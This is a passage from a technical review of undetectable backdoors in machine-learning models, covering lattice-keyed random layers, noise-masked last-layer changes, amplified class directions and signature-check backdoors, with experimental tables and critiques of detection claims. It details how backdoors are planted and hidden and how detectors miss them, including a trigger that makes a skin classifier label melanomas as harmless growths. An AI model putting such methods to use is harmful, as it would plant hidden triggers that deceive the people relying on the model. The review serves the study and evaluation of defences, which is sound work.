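Bogdanov and colleagues conclude that the backdoor strength is about 10^9. They acknowledge that such a key is not statistically undetectable, because it is far too good to occur in an honest matrix. A key weak enough to be statistically undetectable would beat the best search by more than a hundredfold at m = 10, but only about threefold at m = 30. The searches also tried only entries of −1, 0 and 1. The experimenters estimate that a wider range of up to 128 could improve an outsider's result by as much as a factor of 128, which would remove most of the lead even at m = 10.

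They also tested whether the rows of a 100 by 30 backdoored matrix were Gaussian, and every p-value exceeded 0.1. As with the random Fourier tests, this is weak evidence, because the test does not check specifically for the one direction in which the rows are unusual.

A fourth algorithm, Lenstra–Lenstra–Lovász (LLL), searches for short vectors in a lattice and can find the key if κ is small enough. The experimenters used a lattice where the squared length of a candidate x is ‖x‖² + ‖Ax‖²/(κ²n). When κ is tiny, the second term makes almost every candidate extremely long, so the planted key stands out as a short vector. With n equal to 10m/3 and no larger than 50, LLL failed whenever κ was at least 10^(−m/3), which is 10^(−5) for m = 15. The experimenters expect rounding errors to make LLL fail above n = 50, although a determined tester could calculate with more digits.

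*Lattice-Based Methods Surpass Sum-of-Squares in Clustering* (Zadik, Song and colleagues, 2021) explains why LLL works only in this extreme range. LLL can recover a hidden list of signs when the list satisfies its equations exactly or with exponentially small errors, but it fails when the errors are larger.

This leaves a range in which the key is too good to occur by chance but not good enough for LLL to find. Bogdanov and colleagues think it plausible that no efficient test can detect the backdoor there, but they have no proof. *Computational Hardness of Certifying Bounds on Constrained PCA Problems* (2019) provides some support, with calculations indicating that no efficient algorithm can reliably tell whether random vectors are all nearly perpendicular to a hidden list of signs when there are fewer vectors than dimensions. But the calculations cover only a broad but limited family of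 algorithms, and Zadik and colleagues showed that LLL can succeed where that family fails, at least when the errors are negligible.

### The constraints in practice

Undetectability depends only on the frozen Gaussian layer, since the attacker trains the later layers honestly. The limit on how much those layers stretch distances keeps them from separating the two inputs that the key brought together, and the limit on shrinking keeps outsiders from finding collisions in those layers without solving the hard problem in the first layer.

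Ordinary classification heads violate the limit on how much a layer can shrink differences, because any layer that reduces the number of dimensions maps some differences to zero. The last layer of a ten-category classifier, for example, reduces hundreds of numbers to ten. Bogdanov and colleagues therefore demonstrated the backdoor on embeddings and attached the classifier afterwards, so the guarantee does not cover it. The ordinary ReLU also violates this limit, because it turns every negative number into zero. An attacker could still plant the key in a network with ReLUs and a classification head. Changing a picture with the key would often leave its label unchanged, but so would many other changes, since a classifier gives the same label to a vast number of pictures.

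Some researchers limit how far their networks can stretch distances, to make them more robust to small changes in the input. The leaky ReLU is also common. Requiring that no later layer discard information is much less common, since image classifiers typically shrink their internal representations step by step.

The requirement for whole-number inputs is more restrictive for measurements stored with many digits than for text or 8-bit images. Computers store every number with limited precision, so the requirement seems easy to meet, but finer precision helps outsiders. When inputs can take more values, rounding a direction that A maps to zero causes less error relative to the change in the input.

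The frozen first layer is the part of the construction furthest from current practice. Image networks usually learn their first layer. In a convolutional network, that layer applies the same small set of weights at every position instead of mixing all the pixels at random. Language models begin with a learned table of vectors for words and word fragments. Bogdanov and colleagues suspect that the result extends to other random compressing matrices, but that extension would not cover a layer that training changes.

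The attack may be more relevant to random compression outside neural networks. The 2025 paper by Bogdanov and colleagues proposes using a rounded random projection as a compact fingerprint for data such as greyscale images, because no efficient attacker could find two images whose fingerprints badly misrepresent the distance between them. That guarantee assumes someone honest drew the matrix, since a supplier who chose it could plant a key. Here too, users would need to supply the random numbers themselves.

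## Case 3: noise-masked changes to pretrained image classifiers

The backdoors in Cases 1 and 2 need a layer of random weights that training never changes, and most image classifiers have no such layer. In May 2026, Choudhary and colleagues published Sparse Backdoor, an attack that starts from an ordinary pretrained classifier. It changes only the last layers and masks the changes with Gaussian noise. Its method of hiding the key comes from the 2022 backdoor for random ReLU networks.

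### The random ReLU network

The honest version of that network averages the outputs of one random ReLU layer and answers +1 if the average exceeds a threshold. The layer has m rows, each a list of d independent standard Gaussian numbers. In the usual notation, an honest row comes from N(0, I). The attacker instead draws every row from

N(0, I + θvvᵀ),

where v is a secret random direction of length 1 with k nonzero entries. A row's product with v then has variance 1 + θ instead of 1, while the row remains ordinary noise in every perpendicular direction. The number θ is the strength of the hidden signal.

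To use the backdoor, the attacker adds λv to an input. With θ = 1, λ = 2 and an input of length 1 at right angles to v, the products initially have variance 1, and their average after the ReLU is about 0.40. Adding λv raises the variance to 1 + 2² × 2 = 9. The average rises to about 1.20 because the ReLU keeps the larger positive products and sets the negative ones to zero. This average exceeds any threshold that is useful for ordinary inputs. The trigger can change the output from −1 to +1 but not from +1 to −1.

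As with random Fourier features, an outsider who has the weights can do better than the key holder. When m equals d, a step of length 1 along the sum of all the rows brings the average to about 1.20, the same as the key holder's step, which is twice as long. The honest network is also a poor classifier. Its average is nearly proportional to the input's length, so it can barely separate inputs of equal length, which are the inputs the 2022 proof assumes.

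Goldwasser and colleagues say they did not try to optimise the construction. Their hardness result applies when m is of the same order as d, k is at most about √d, and θ stays bounded as the network grows. The number of rows matters because each row gives a tester another sample of the suspect distribution.

### Moving the signal into a trained network

In a typical image classifier, an encoder turns the picture into a list of features, and one or more fully connected layers turn those features into a score for each class. The classifier picks the class with the highest score. The final layer has a list of weights, called a column, for each class, and the class's score is essentially the dot product of its column and the features.

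Sparse Backdoor does not change the encoder. The attacker first finds a faint fixed pattern that, when added to almost any picture, shifts the features by some distance β along a direction v. The attacker then adds independent Gaussian noise and a different random multiple of v to each class's column of weights. A triggered picture raises each class's score by β times that class's multiple. The target class gets the largest multiple, so its score rises most. The features of clean pictures should have only a small component along v, so the added multiples should have little effect on their scores. If there are several fully connected layers, the attacker passes the signal from one to the next through a new direction in each.

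The argument for undetectability has four steps:

1. Adding only the noise to the original classifier leaves its answers unchanged.
2. A sound detector, which never rejects a harmless model, must therefore accept the noised model if the original was harmless.
3. The backdoored model differs from the noised one only by the multiples of v, so telling them apart amounts to sparse PCA detection.
4. Sparse PCA detection is hard at the signal strength the attacker uses.

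If all four hold, an efficient sound detector must also accept nearly every backdoored model.

The third step is a reduction. Suppose a program could tell the two kinds of model apart. Someone could then use it to test whether ten lists of 512 numbers are pure noise or contain a hidden sparse direction, by scaling the lists down and adding them to the ten columns of a clean classifier. Pure noise produces a noised clean model and a hidden direction produces a backdoored one, so the program's output reveals which kind of lists they were. The reduction works even if the program is given the original weights.

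### Whether the noise is harmless

The noise can change an answer only if it moves the scores enough to overcome the margin, the gap between the highest score and the next. Choudhary and colleagues assume that almost all inputs from the data distribution have at least some fixed margin, and that the attacker keeps the noise too weak to overcome it. They checked this on three networks and three datasets, and found that the noised and original models gave the same answer on 97.17% to 99.97% of test images, with accuracy differing by at most 0.24 percentage points. The smallest network satisfied the formal condition (a margin at least twice the change in any score) on only 77% to 88% of images, but the noise changed far fewer answers than this worst-case condition allows.

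However, a backdoor acts on inputs that rarely occur in the data, and the margin assumption does not cover them. Every classifier also has inputs so close to a decision boundary that the slightest noise changes their classification, so the original and noised models never compute exactly the same function. When Choudhary and colleagues tested the noised models on the triggers from their own attack, success rates stayed within one percentage point of those on the original models. Random noise too weak to affect ordinary photographs is unlikely to create a reliable backdoor by accident, so this step seems safe in practice even though the proof does not fully establish it.

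### The dispute over the reference distribution

Eggen and colleagues object that noised weights do not occur naturally. Choudhary and colleagues maintain that they do not need to, because whether a model has a backdoor depends only on how it classifies inputs. A harmless model that nobody would normally produce is therefore still a valid counterexample to any detector that rejects it.

A buyer can still refuse every model with unexplained noise, including harmless ones. Honest vendors have little reason to add Gaussian noise to the last layer of a finished classifier, so this policy would lose few honest offers and would also turn away the backdoored models. The theorem does not rule out the policy, because it compares two models that both contain the noise and does not guarantee that the backdoored model resembles the original. In Case 1, by contrast, the customer ordered a method that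 uses random weights, so refusing random weights would mean refusing the product.

The policy requires the buyer to notice the noise. If the model is a modified copy of a public one, the buyer can reveal the noise by subtracting the published weights. If the vendor trained the model privately, the buyer has no published weights to subtract and would have to recognise the noise among the learned weights. The published detection tests do not address this, since they compare backdoored models with noised models rather than untouched ones.

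### Where the secret direction comes from

Sparse PCA detection is thought to be hard when the hidden direction is random. Eggen and colleagues give this as one reason why the 2022 proof does not cover their attack, in which a tester could estimate the key. Sparse Backdoor has a similar weakness because the attacker must use optimisation to find a direction along which a small change in the pixels can move the features.

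In the basic version, the attacker picks k feature coordinates at random and then optimises a pattern that mainly moves those coordinates, so the encoder influences the values but not the positions. The experiments used a stronger variant, in which the attacker builds v from the directions in which the features move most easily. This v is generally not sparse in the network's own coordinates. Choudhary and colleagues reply that it becomes sparse after a rotation of the coordinates, and that rotations do not affect hardness. But any direction is sparse in coordinates chosen to fit it. The supposed hardness comes from sparsity, because exhaustive search could find a sparse direction with fewer samples than efficient methods need. For directions without sparsity, the guarantees of ordinary PCA, which looks for the direction of greatest variance, are already the best possible, according to *Sparse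 PCA Beyond Covariance Thresholding* (2023).

Choudhary and colleagues also argue that v is unpredictable, because the optimisation ends in a different place for each random starting pattern. But a defender has the same encoder, so they can run the optimisation many times and easily check each candidate direction by measuring whether the columns vary unusually along it. Nobody has reported whether such candidates come close enough to the attacker's direction to reveal it. The measurements do show that v is not a typical random direction, since clean features in two of the three networks had 1.3 to 3.4 times as large a component along v as along a random sparse direction.

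The experiments also depart from the sparse PCA problem in how the multiples are assigned. The problem's samples are independent, but the attacker gives the most negative multiples to the classes that already respond most strongly to v. Someone carrying out the reduction would need to know v to copy this step. Choudhary and colleagues argue that the ordering does not help a tester who does not know v, which is plausible, but their argument is not a reduction. A similar gap arises in networks with two fully connected layers, because the multiples in the first layer determine the direction in the second.

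### The hardness condition at real sizes

The theorem requires θ, here the variance of the multiples divided by the variance of the noise in each weight, to be much smaller than k√(log d / n) as the width d grows. The number of samples, n, is the number of columns the attacker changes. For ResNet-18, a widely used convolutional network, d is 512 and k is 22, and a ten-class task gives ten columns. The natural logarithm of 512 is 6.24, so the limit is

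22 × √(6.24 / 10) ≈ 17.

Choudhary and colleagues report that θ/k ranged from 419 to 1,164 for this network. That puts θ between about 9,200 and 25,600, at least 500 times the limit, and at these sizes the formula gives no support for hardness. The researchers describe their settings as compatible with the theorem because θ/k did not rise with width across their three networks, but a condition about growth does not show whether any particular network is large enough.

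The next table compares θ with two other thresholds. Brennan and Bresler, in *Optimal Average-Case Reductions to Sparse PCA* (2019), give √(k log d / n) as the level below which no test can succeed, however much computation it uses. *Sparse PCA Beyond Covariance Thresholding* gives √(d/n) as the level above which ordinary PCA works. All these formulas omit constant factors. ViT is a Vision Transformer, and ConvNet is a small convolutional network whose figures are for the first of its two fully connected layers.

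| | ConvNet | ResNet-18 | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width d | 4,096 | 512 | 384 |
| Nonzero entries k | 32 | 22 | 19 |
| Changed columns n | 39 | 10 | 10 |
| Too few samples for any test below | 2.6 | 3.7 | 3.4 |
| Ordinary PCA works above | 10 | 7.2 | 6.2 |
| Limit in the theorem | 15 | 17 | 15 |
| θ in the experiments | 4,100–16,400 | 9,200–25,600 | 6,400–12,500 |

At such values of θ, detection is easy for anyone with the original weights. In ResNet-18, the multiples of v are typically several times as long as the noise around them. A tester who subtracts the original weights would find most of the ten changes close to a single line, whereas ten samples of pure noise in 512 dimensions would be nearly perpendicular to one another. A buyer without the original weights cannot do this, but the theorem was supposed to rule out detection even by testers who have them.

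Even a θ just under 17 would not be safe. The theorem's limit marks where diagonal thresholding, which checks each coordinate separately for extra variance, begins to work. Diagonal thresholding beats ordinary PCA only when k is much smaller than √d, but Choudhary and colleagues set k to about √d for ResNet-18 and ViT, where ordinary PCA works better. With θ = 17 and ten columns, a tester who knew the original weights and the noise level could reach a distinguishing advantage of about 0.5 just by adding up the squared changes.

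### Too little computing or too few samples

The claim that sparse PCA detection is computationally hard goes back to *Computational Lower Bounds for Sparse PCA* (Berthet and Rigollet, 2013), which derives it from the presumed hardness of planted clique. The claim concerns signals strong enough for an exhaustive search to find but too weak for any efficient method. At width 512, the threshold is 3.7 for exhaustive search and 7.2 for ordinary PCA, a factor of about two. The formulas omit constants that could easily close this gap. The gap grows slowly with width, and would reach a factor of about 8.5 at a width of one million if k still equals √d.

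Below the gap, the signal stays hidden because ten columns are too few samples. According to *Sparse PCA via Covariance Thresholding* (2013), even an algorithm with unlimited computing power can reliably locate the nonzero entries only if there are at most about n/log d of them. For ten columns of 512 numbers, that limit is below two, and the attacker uses 22. A direct calculation shows that no test of the ten columns can detect the signal with an advantage above about 0.05 if θ is just below 1 and v has random positions and signs. The attacker would then have a statistical guarantee, which is better than the theorem's because it needs no unproved conjecture.

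However, a signal that weak would be useless in the published attack. At θ = 1 the multiples of v are no stronger than the noise along v, and the first step of the argument requires noise too weak to change any answer. In ResNet-18, the noise moved the scores by at most about 0.3 on 99% of images, while the average margin was at least 6.6. To overcome a typical margin, the hidden signal must be about twenty times as strong as the noise, unless the trigger moves the features much further than their own length. Since θ is a ratio of squares, it must then be at least several hundred.

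The attacker therefore needs a signal much stronger than the noise, but the proof holds only if the signal is not much stronger. Wider layers ease this conflict because their noise can hide a stronger signal. But with ten columns, the final layer would need about 850 million inputs to hide a θ of 9,200 from ordinary PCA.

### Success rates and accuracy

Choudhary and colleagues ran the attack on CIFAR-10, SVHN (house-number digits) and GTSRB (traffic signs in 43 classes). The trigger changed each pixel value by at most 24 on a scale of 0 to 255. The table gives percentages averaged over ten runs. Its last column shows how often the same trigger made a clean model with added noise predict the target class.

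| Data | Network | Clean accuracy | Backdoored accuracy | Attack success | Success without backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ConvNet | 80.2 | 74.1 | 99.5 | 0.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 86.8 | 78.3 | 93.5 | 1.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | ViT | 97.5 | 97.3 | 99.6 | 18.8 |
| SVHN | ConvNet | 91.1 | 85.2 | 75.5 | 29.0 |
| SVHN | ResNet-18 | 94.3 | 85.2 | 80.4 | 0.9 |
| SVHN | ViT | 96.9 | 95.5 | 95.5 | 0.4 |
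| GTSRB | ConvNet | 88.7 | 80.8 | 75.0 | 12.4 |
| GTSRB | ResNet-18 | 94.4 | 87.4 | 60.8 | 2.8 |
| GTSRB | ViT | 98.0 | 97.6 | 70.8 | 1.2 |

The changed weights clearly cause most of the attack's success, and the attack works on networks that people use. It was less dependable on traffic signs, where success varied between runs with a standard deviation of 24 to 29 points, though an attacker could try several directions and keep the best. The comparison with clean models does not measure the backdoor's strength, because the attacker optimised the trigger for the planted direction rather than for fooling a clean model. Smaller changes than this can usually fool classifiers without special protection if they are tailored to each picture. The key holder's advantage is that one fixed pattern works for most pictures, with no further access to the model.

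Choudhary and colleagues summarise the accuracy losses on CIFAR-10 as 1.5 to 8.5 points. Across all nine pairs, the losses in the table run from 0.2 to 9.1 points, and the two convolutional networks lost at least 5.9 points every time. These losses are evidence against undetectability, because measuring accuracy is an efficient test and the noise alone barely lowers accuracy. For ResNet-18 on SVHN, the noised clean models averaged 94.3% accuracy (standard deviation 0.3 points), while the backdoored ones averaged 85.2% (standard deviation 5.2 points). A tester who knew what accuracy to expect and rejected every model below 93% would seldom be wrong. The Vision Transformer lost at most 1.4 points, so a buyer could more easily overlook the change. Further training on clean data recovers some of the lost accuracy, and it removes the backdoor in some networks but not in others.

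### The three detectors

The detection experiment used three existing programs that try to reconstruct a trigger. Neural Cleanse searches for an unusually small change to the picture that makes the network assign every picture to one class, FeatureRE searches among the network's internal features, and UNICORN combines the two approaches. For each of the nine pairs, Choudhary and colleagues gave each program ten backdoored models and ten clean models with added noise. The mean distinguishing advantage was 0.14 for Neural Cleanse, 0.01 for FeatureRE and 0.21 for UNICORN, with an average of 0.12 across the three.

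These averages ignore the direction of each difference, so even random guessing would put them above zero. The total verdicts are more informative. Neural Cleanse flagged 30 of the 90 backdoored models and 31 of the 90 clean ones, so it did not distinguish between them. In eight of the nine pairs, FeatureRE gave every model the same verdict. UNICORN flagged 28 backdoored models and 15 clean ones, a difference that would be fairly unlikely by chance. It did best on ResNet-18 with SVHN, where it flagged nine of the ten backdoored models but also four of the ten clean ones.

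None of the three programs checks for extra variance in the weights. Choudhary and colleagues considered a detector designed for their attack unnecessary because it would have to solve sparse PCA detection. But at the signal strengths they used, anyone who has the original weights can solve that problem with ordinary PCA. The results therefore show that general-purpose trigger searches often miss the backdoor, but not how reliably a tester could detect it with only the delivered model and knowledge of what kind of change to look for.

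## Case 4: amplifying directions a trained classifier already has

Sparse Backdoor leaves unexplained noise in a classifier's last layers, and a buyer who notices it can refuse the model. In May 2026, Eggen and colleagues published an attack that strengthens a direction the classifier has already learned for separating two of its classes. Because the attack uses an existing direction and adds no noise, the result might pass for an ordinary product of training. They conjecture that the change is undetectable but have no proof.

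### How the attack works

Before training, the attacker inserts an extra linear layer between the network's features and its output layer. This layer maps 512 numbers to 512 in ResNet-18 and 768 to 768 in the Vision Transformer (ViT). The attacker trains the network honestly, then runs pictures from a source class and a target class through it and records the extra layer's outputs. The attacker then fits a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, to tell the two sets of outputs apart. The direction perpendicular to its boundary points from the source class towards the target class. The attacker keeps the largest entries of this direction (apparently about a tenth of them), sets the rest to zero and scales the result to length 1 to get the secret direction ν.

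The attacker then increases the variance of the layer's weights along ν. If the weights have variance σ², the aim is to give them the covariance

σ²I + θννᵀ,

which has the same form as in the random ReLU network that Case 3 builds on. To get there, the attacker computes a lower-triangular matrix L for which LLᵀ equals this covariance, and replaces the layer's weight matrix W with LW/σ. Take a layer of two neurons with σ = 1, θ = 3 and ν = (0.71, 0.71). A pair of weights (w₁, w₂) becomes (1.58w₁, 0.95w₁ + 1.26w₂). If w₁ and w₂ are independent Gaussian numbers, their variance along ν rises from 1 to 4, while their variance at right angles to ν stays at 1.

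Two linear layers in a row are equivalent to one, so the attacker can multiply the extra layer into the output layer and deliver a network with the standard architecture. This network differs from the honestly trained one only in the output layer, which has about 5,000 weights for a ten-class task on ResNet-18. In the experiments, the extra layer had a ReLU during training. The attacker has to remove the ReLU before merging the layers, which also changes the classifier.

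A separate optimisation produces the trigger, a faint pattern of pixel changes chosen to push the extra layer's output as far as possible along ν. The optimisation uses at most 500 pictures from the source class, and the attacker then adds the same pattern to any picture from that class. In one test, the pattern makes a skin-lesion classifier label melanomas as dermatofibromas, which are harmless growths.

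### What the sparse PCA proof no longer covers

The 2022 proof requires a random secret direction and independent Gaussian weights. Here the direction comes from the data, so a tester can estimate it by fitting the same kind of logistic regression. For a ten-class network, the tester would have only 45 pairs of classes to try. Eggen and colleagues note that such directions vary between training runs and with the choice of pictures, but they concede that directions representing similar concepts are not random relative to each other.

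Training also correlates the weights, so multiplying them by L is no longer equivalent to drawing them from the intended distribution. In the two-neuron example, L spreads the first neuron's weights over both neurons but keeps the second neuron's weights on that neuron and enlarges them slightly. A pure stretch along ν would treat the two neurons alike. This difference does not matter for independent Gaussian weights, but in a trained layer it makes the effect depend on the arbitrary order of the neurons. Eggen and colleagues assume that the weights are close enough to independent for the method to work, and the attack's success supports this assumption, but the proof still does not apply.

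The strength of the planted signal is also a problem. In a Gaussian layer with as many inputs as outputs, ordinary PCA can find a hidden direction once θ exceeds σ². The experiments used θ = 0.1, which is below that threshold only if the weights have a standard deviation above 0.32. Weights in a layer of this width usually start with a standard deviation of around 0.03 to 0.06. Unless training made the weights at least five times larger, PCA would easily find the planted direction in a layer of random weights. If the direction is hidden, the structure that training creates must be hiding it, and the hardness of sparse PCA detection contributes nothing.

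### The conjecture

Eggen and colleagues express detection as a choice between two hypotheses about the extra layer's weights:

- H₀, the model is clean: the weights come from μ(0, S).
- H₁, the model has a backdoor: they come from μ(0, S′ + θννᵀ).

Here μ is an unknown distribution with mean zero, S is the covariance that training produces, and S′ combines that covariance with the σ²I term. The tester gets one set of weights and also knows θ and ν. The conjecture is that, for some settings, no practical test can reject H₀ with a useful probability of success.

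A tester who knows the amplified direction ν can calculate the variance along it almost instantly, so detecting the amplification is not computationally intractable, despite claims that it is. Sparse PCA detection is hard because the tester has to search for the direction, which is unnecessary here. The remaining difficulty is statistical, because the tester does not know how much variance an honest network would have along ν. A good sample of honest networks, rather than a faster computer, would help the tester estimate this.

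The conjecture therefore depends on the assumption that the defender has no clean model for comparison. Eggen and colleagues justify this assumption by pointing to customers who outsource training because they lack the computing power, expertise or full training data to do it alone. This is a reasonable description of many customers, but the assumption makes the standard much weaker than the 2022 definition, under which the tester knows the honest training procedure and may run it.

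Even a customer with few resources could build a partial reference for checking the delivered network. The attack changes only the output layer, so the customer could keep the earlier layers and fit a new output layer to some labelled pictures, which takes little computing. The new layer would not match an honest vendor's exactly, but comparing the delivered layer with it might reveal an unusually strong response between one pair of classes. The customer could also use the new layer in place of the delivered one.

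The phrase "for some settings" also matters, because no test could detect a backdoor with θ close to zero, but such a backdoor would do almost nothing. A useful conjecture would have to name a range of θ that is both hard to detect and strong enough to work, and Eggen and colleagues acknowledge that they have not defined one. They measured how θ affects the attack on ResNet-18 with a set of blood-cell images. At θ = 0.01, the trigger succeeded 24% of the time, not far above the 19% it achieved on clean models in the main experiment. At 0.025, a quarter of the strength used in the main experiments, it succeeded 88% of the time, and at 0.1, 97%, with no loss of accuracy. At θ = 1 it always succeeded, but accuracy fell from 98% to 81%. Even at θ = 0.025, PCA would reveal the direction if the weights were otherwise random with a standard deviation below 0.16.

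### Why an outlier need not be a backdoor

The argument for the conjecture is that trained weights already contain directions of unusually high variance. The eigenvalues of a matrix's sample covariance measure the variance along its main directions. For a square matrix of independent random numbers with variance σ², the Marchenko–Pastur law gives a range of 0 to 4σ² for these eigenvalues. An eigenvalue well above 4σ² means that the matrix is not pure noise, but ordinary training can produce one.

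Studies of trained networks support this. *Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) describes weight matrices in which most eigenvalues look random and a few lie far outside the random range, and attributes these outliers to what the network has learned. In one experiment in *Spectral Evolution and Invariance in Linear-width Neural Networks* (2022), the weight matrix of a network trained on a function of five hidden features had five leading outliers, whose directions aligned closely with those features. *Spectral Dynamics in Deep Networks* (2026) derives when outliers appear. A random matrix starts with none, and they emerge one after another as training updates accumulate.

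A detector that rejected every model with an outlier would therefore reject most honestly trained models. The attack also adds variance along a direction between two classes, where one would expect a trained classifier to have some already.

A tester can still measure how large an outlier is by comparing the variance along one of the 45 class directions with the variance along the other 44. If it is many times larger, training is a less convincing explanation, although some pairs of classes are naturally harder to separate than others. In histograms that Eggen and colleagues published, the backdoored layers also have slightly more weights far from zero than their clean counterparts, a difference that is visible without examining any particular direction.

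All these comparisons concern the extra layer, which the customer never receives. After merging, a customer with a ten-class classifier sees ten rows of weights instead of 512, and the Marchenko–Pastur range that Eggen and colleagues use to choose the layer's size describes only the matrix before merging. Merging probably makes detection harder, because it discards information. But the customer also has the rest of the network, including the features the output layer acts on. A white-box guarantee would have to give the tester these as well, and the conjecture as stated does not.

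### The results

Eggen and colleagues started from networks pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and trained them for five more epochs (passes through the data) on each of four datasets: CIFAR-10 and three medical collections of blood cells, skin lesions and tissue samples. They picked the source and target classes at random. The table gives the share of triggered pictures that received the target label, averaged over ten runs, and the accuracy on ordinary pictures.

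| Network and data | Source → target | Trigger on clean model | Trigger on backdoored model | Clean accuracy | Backdoored accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, blood | Basophil → eosinophil | 0.19 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-18, blood | Erythroblast → basophil | 0.49 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | Deer → horse | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | Ship → truck | 0.33 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
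| ResNet-18, skin | Mole → vascular lesion | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| ResNet-18, skin | Melanoma → dermatofibroma | 0.57 | 0.98 | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| ResNet-18, tissue | Background → debris | 0.53 | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.84 |
| ResNet-18, tissue | Lymphocytes → debris | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| ViT, blood | Basophil → eosinophil | 0.00 | 0.89 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| ViT, blood | Lymphocyte → monocyte | 0.25 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
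| ViT, CIFAR-10 | Automobile → truck | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| ViT, CIFAR-10 | Truck → automobile | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| ViT, skin | Basal cell carcinoma → melanoma | 0.88 | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| ViT, skin | Melanoma → dermatofibroma | 0.52 | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| ViT, tissue | Adipose → background | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| ViT, tissue | Lymphocytes → debris | 0.28 | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.91 |

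The triggers worked reliably on the backdoored models. Eggen and colleagues call the loss of accuracy minimal, which is fair for the Vision Transformer and for the blood cell dataset. On the other three datasets, ResNet-18 lost between 3 and 9 points. As in Case 3, losses of that size could reveal the backdoor.

Neural Cleanse, the trigger-search program that also did badly in Case 3, detected none of the sixteen backdoors. A detection counted only if the program identified the right target class in at least half of the ten runs, so it may still have detected the backdoor in some models. Its search is also poorly suited to this backdoor, which moves only one source class to the target. Another program, SmoothInv, constructs a trigger for each target class from noisy copies of a picture. Its triggers worked for the planted target but often for other classes too, so it did not reliably identify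 the class the attacker had chosen.

The remaining defences tried to remove the backdoor by pruning, fine-tuning or otherwise changing the weights. Eggen and colleagues argue that a formal proof would have limited practical use because defences that act on the weights failed. But those defences were general-purpose, and none measured the variance along the directions between classes, the one quantity the attack deliberately changes.

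### Backdoor or ordinary adversarial example

The column for clean models gives the trigger's success rate on networks nobody has tampered with. It averages 53% over the sixteen pairs, against 93% for the backdoored models, so planting the backdoor added about 40 points. The increase was 11 points or less in five pairs and more than 50 points in six. For automobiles and trucks on the Vision Transformer, the difference between 0.91 and 0.95 is within the statistical uncertainty. Eggen and colleagues write that the triggers work on clean models "only slightly less reliably", which is true for some pairs but badly wrong for others.

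The basophil results are the best evidence that changing the weights makes the trigger more effective. On the Vision Transformer, the trigger worked 89% of the time on backdoored models and never on clean ones.

However, as in Case 3, the comparison favours the backdoor, because the attacker optimised each trigger for the backdoored model. A fair test would let a second attacker optimise triggers for the clean model, with the same pictures and the same limit on pixel changes. That would narrow the gap if the second attacker searched well.

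The size of the trigger also affects the column. The optimisation penalises large patterns, and Eggen and colleagues set the penalty separately for each pair, from 0.01 to 18. Among the Vision Transformer runs, the one with the heaviest penalty had a success rate of 0.00 on clean models, and the one with the lightest had 0.96. The optimiser capped each pixel's change at 30 on a scale of 255, or 51 for the two blood-cell pairs. The attacker then doubled the pattern for the Vision Transformer but halved it for ResNet-18. With a large enough change, an attacker can fool almost any ordinary classifier, so a high success rate on clean models may be due more to the trigger than to the network.

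A backdoor in the sense of Goldwasser and colleagues should be useless without its key, but here an outsider who has the delivered model can choose any target class and optimise a pattern for it, just as the attacker did. Amplifying the direction between two classes should make this search easier for the outsider too. The SmoothInv results support this, since the program found working triggers for several classes without any key. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (Abad, 2026) also reports that triggers other than the original can activate the same backdoor.

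It is therefore unclear what the key holder can do that others cannot. Bogdanov and colleagues proved, under lattice assumptions, that the key holder has an advantage in their construction, but Eggen and colleagues neither prove nor measure one. The attacker probably gains only a trigger that is smaller or more reliable than the same effort would yield on an honestly trained model, and outsiders may also be able to find it.

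### Whether the channels were there all along

Eggen and colleagues conclude more broadly that all trained networks contain directions an attacker can exploit, which "need not be planted, only identified". Part of this is almost true by definition, because a classifier that separates two classes in its last layers must have some direction that separates them. An attacker with the weights and some example pictures can find that direction.

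An exploitable channel also requires that a small change to the pixels move the features far enough along that direction to change the answer, and whether it can depends on all the earlier layers. The clean Vision Transformer had a direction separating basophils from eosinophils, but the trigger never moved a picture across the boundary until the attacker amplified that direction. A larger trigger, or one optimised for the clean network, might have succeeded without amplification, but the experiments do not settle this. They also cover only two architectures, both trained in the ordinary way. Networks trained to resist adversarial examples would be a stricter test of a claim about all networks.

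A trigger that already works on an untouched network is an adversarial example. The attacker has changed nothing, so there is nothing to detect, but the attacker also holds no secret. The attacker gains something extra only by increasing θ, which also adds variance to the weights that a tester could find. Choudhary and colleagues faced a similar conflict, because their signal had to be strong enough to use but weak enough to hide. They had a theorem covering weak signals, but nobody has shown where the safe range lies for learned directions, or whether it includes any useful backdoor.

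## Case 5: signature checks and obfuscated networks

In Cases 3 and 4, an outsider with the model could probably do much of what the key holder can. The 2022 signature backdoor avoids this weakness and works with any model, but its mechanism is visible in the weights. In theory, the attacker can hide the mechanism by scrambling the whole network with indistinguishability obfuscation, but nobody can yet do this for a network close to a useful size.

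### The signature check

A digital signature scheme has two keys. The owner uses a secret signing key to compute a signature for a message. Anyone can check the signature with the public verification key, which does not help them sign a new message. Goldwasser and colleagues build the verification key into the model and keep the signing key as the backdoor key. The model treats each input as a message w, a single bit y and a string σ. Its output is

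- (−1)^y, if σ is a valid signature of w and y together;
- the original model's answer, otherwise.

To use the backdoor, the attacker leaves w unchanged, sets y to pick the answer, and writes the matching signature into σ. In a photograph, y and σ can occupy the least significant bits of some pixels, where the change is invisible.

A tester who can only submit inputs would have to forge a signature to see any difference between the backdoored model and the original. Forgery is infeasible if one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse), and their existence is one of the weakest assumptions in cryptography.

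The attacker can build the check from ordinary neurons, because a neural network can compute any logical circuit. These neurons sit beside the original network, and a final switch selects between the two outputs. Someone who traces the connections can find the check and the switch. Goldwasser and colleagues also describe a version with a lattice-based signature, whose arithmetic looks more like that of a trained network, but they could not prove that it is undetectable. Case 6 covers later work that compiles such checks into the weights of a language model.

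### Image classifiers

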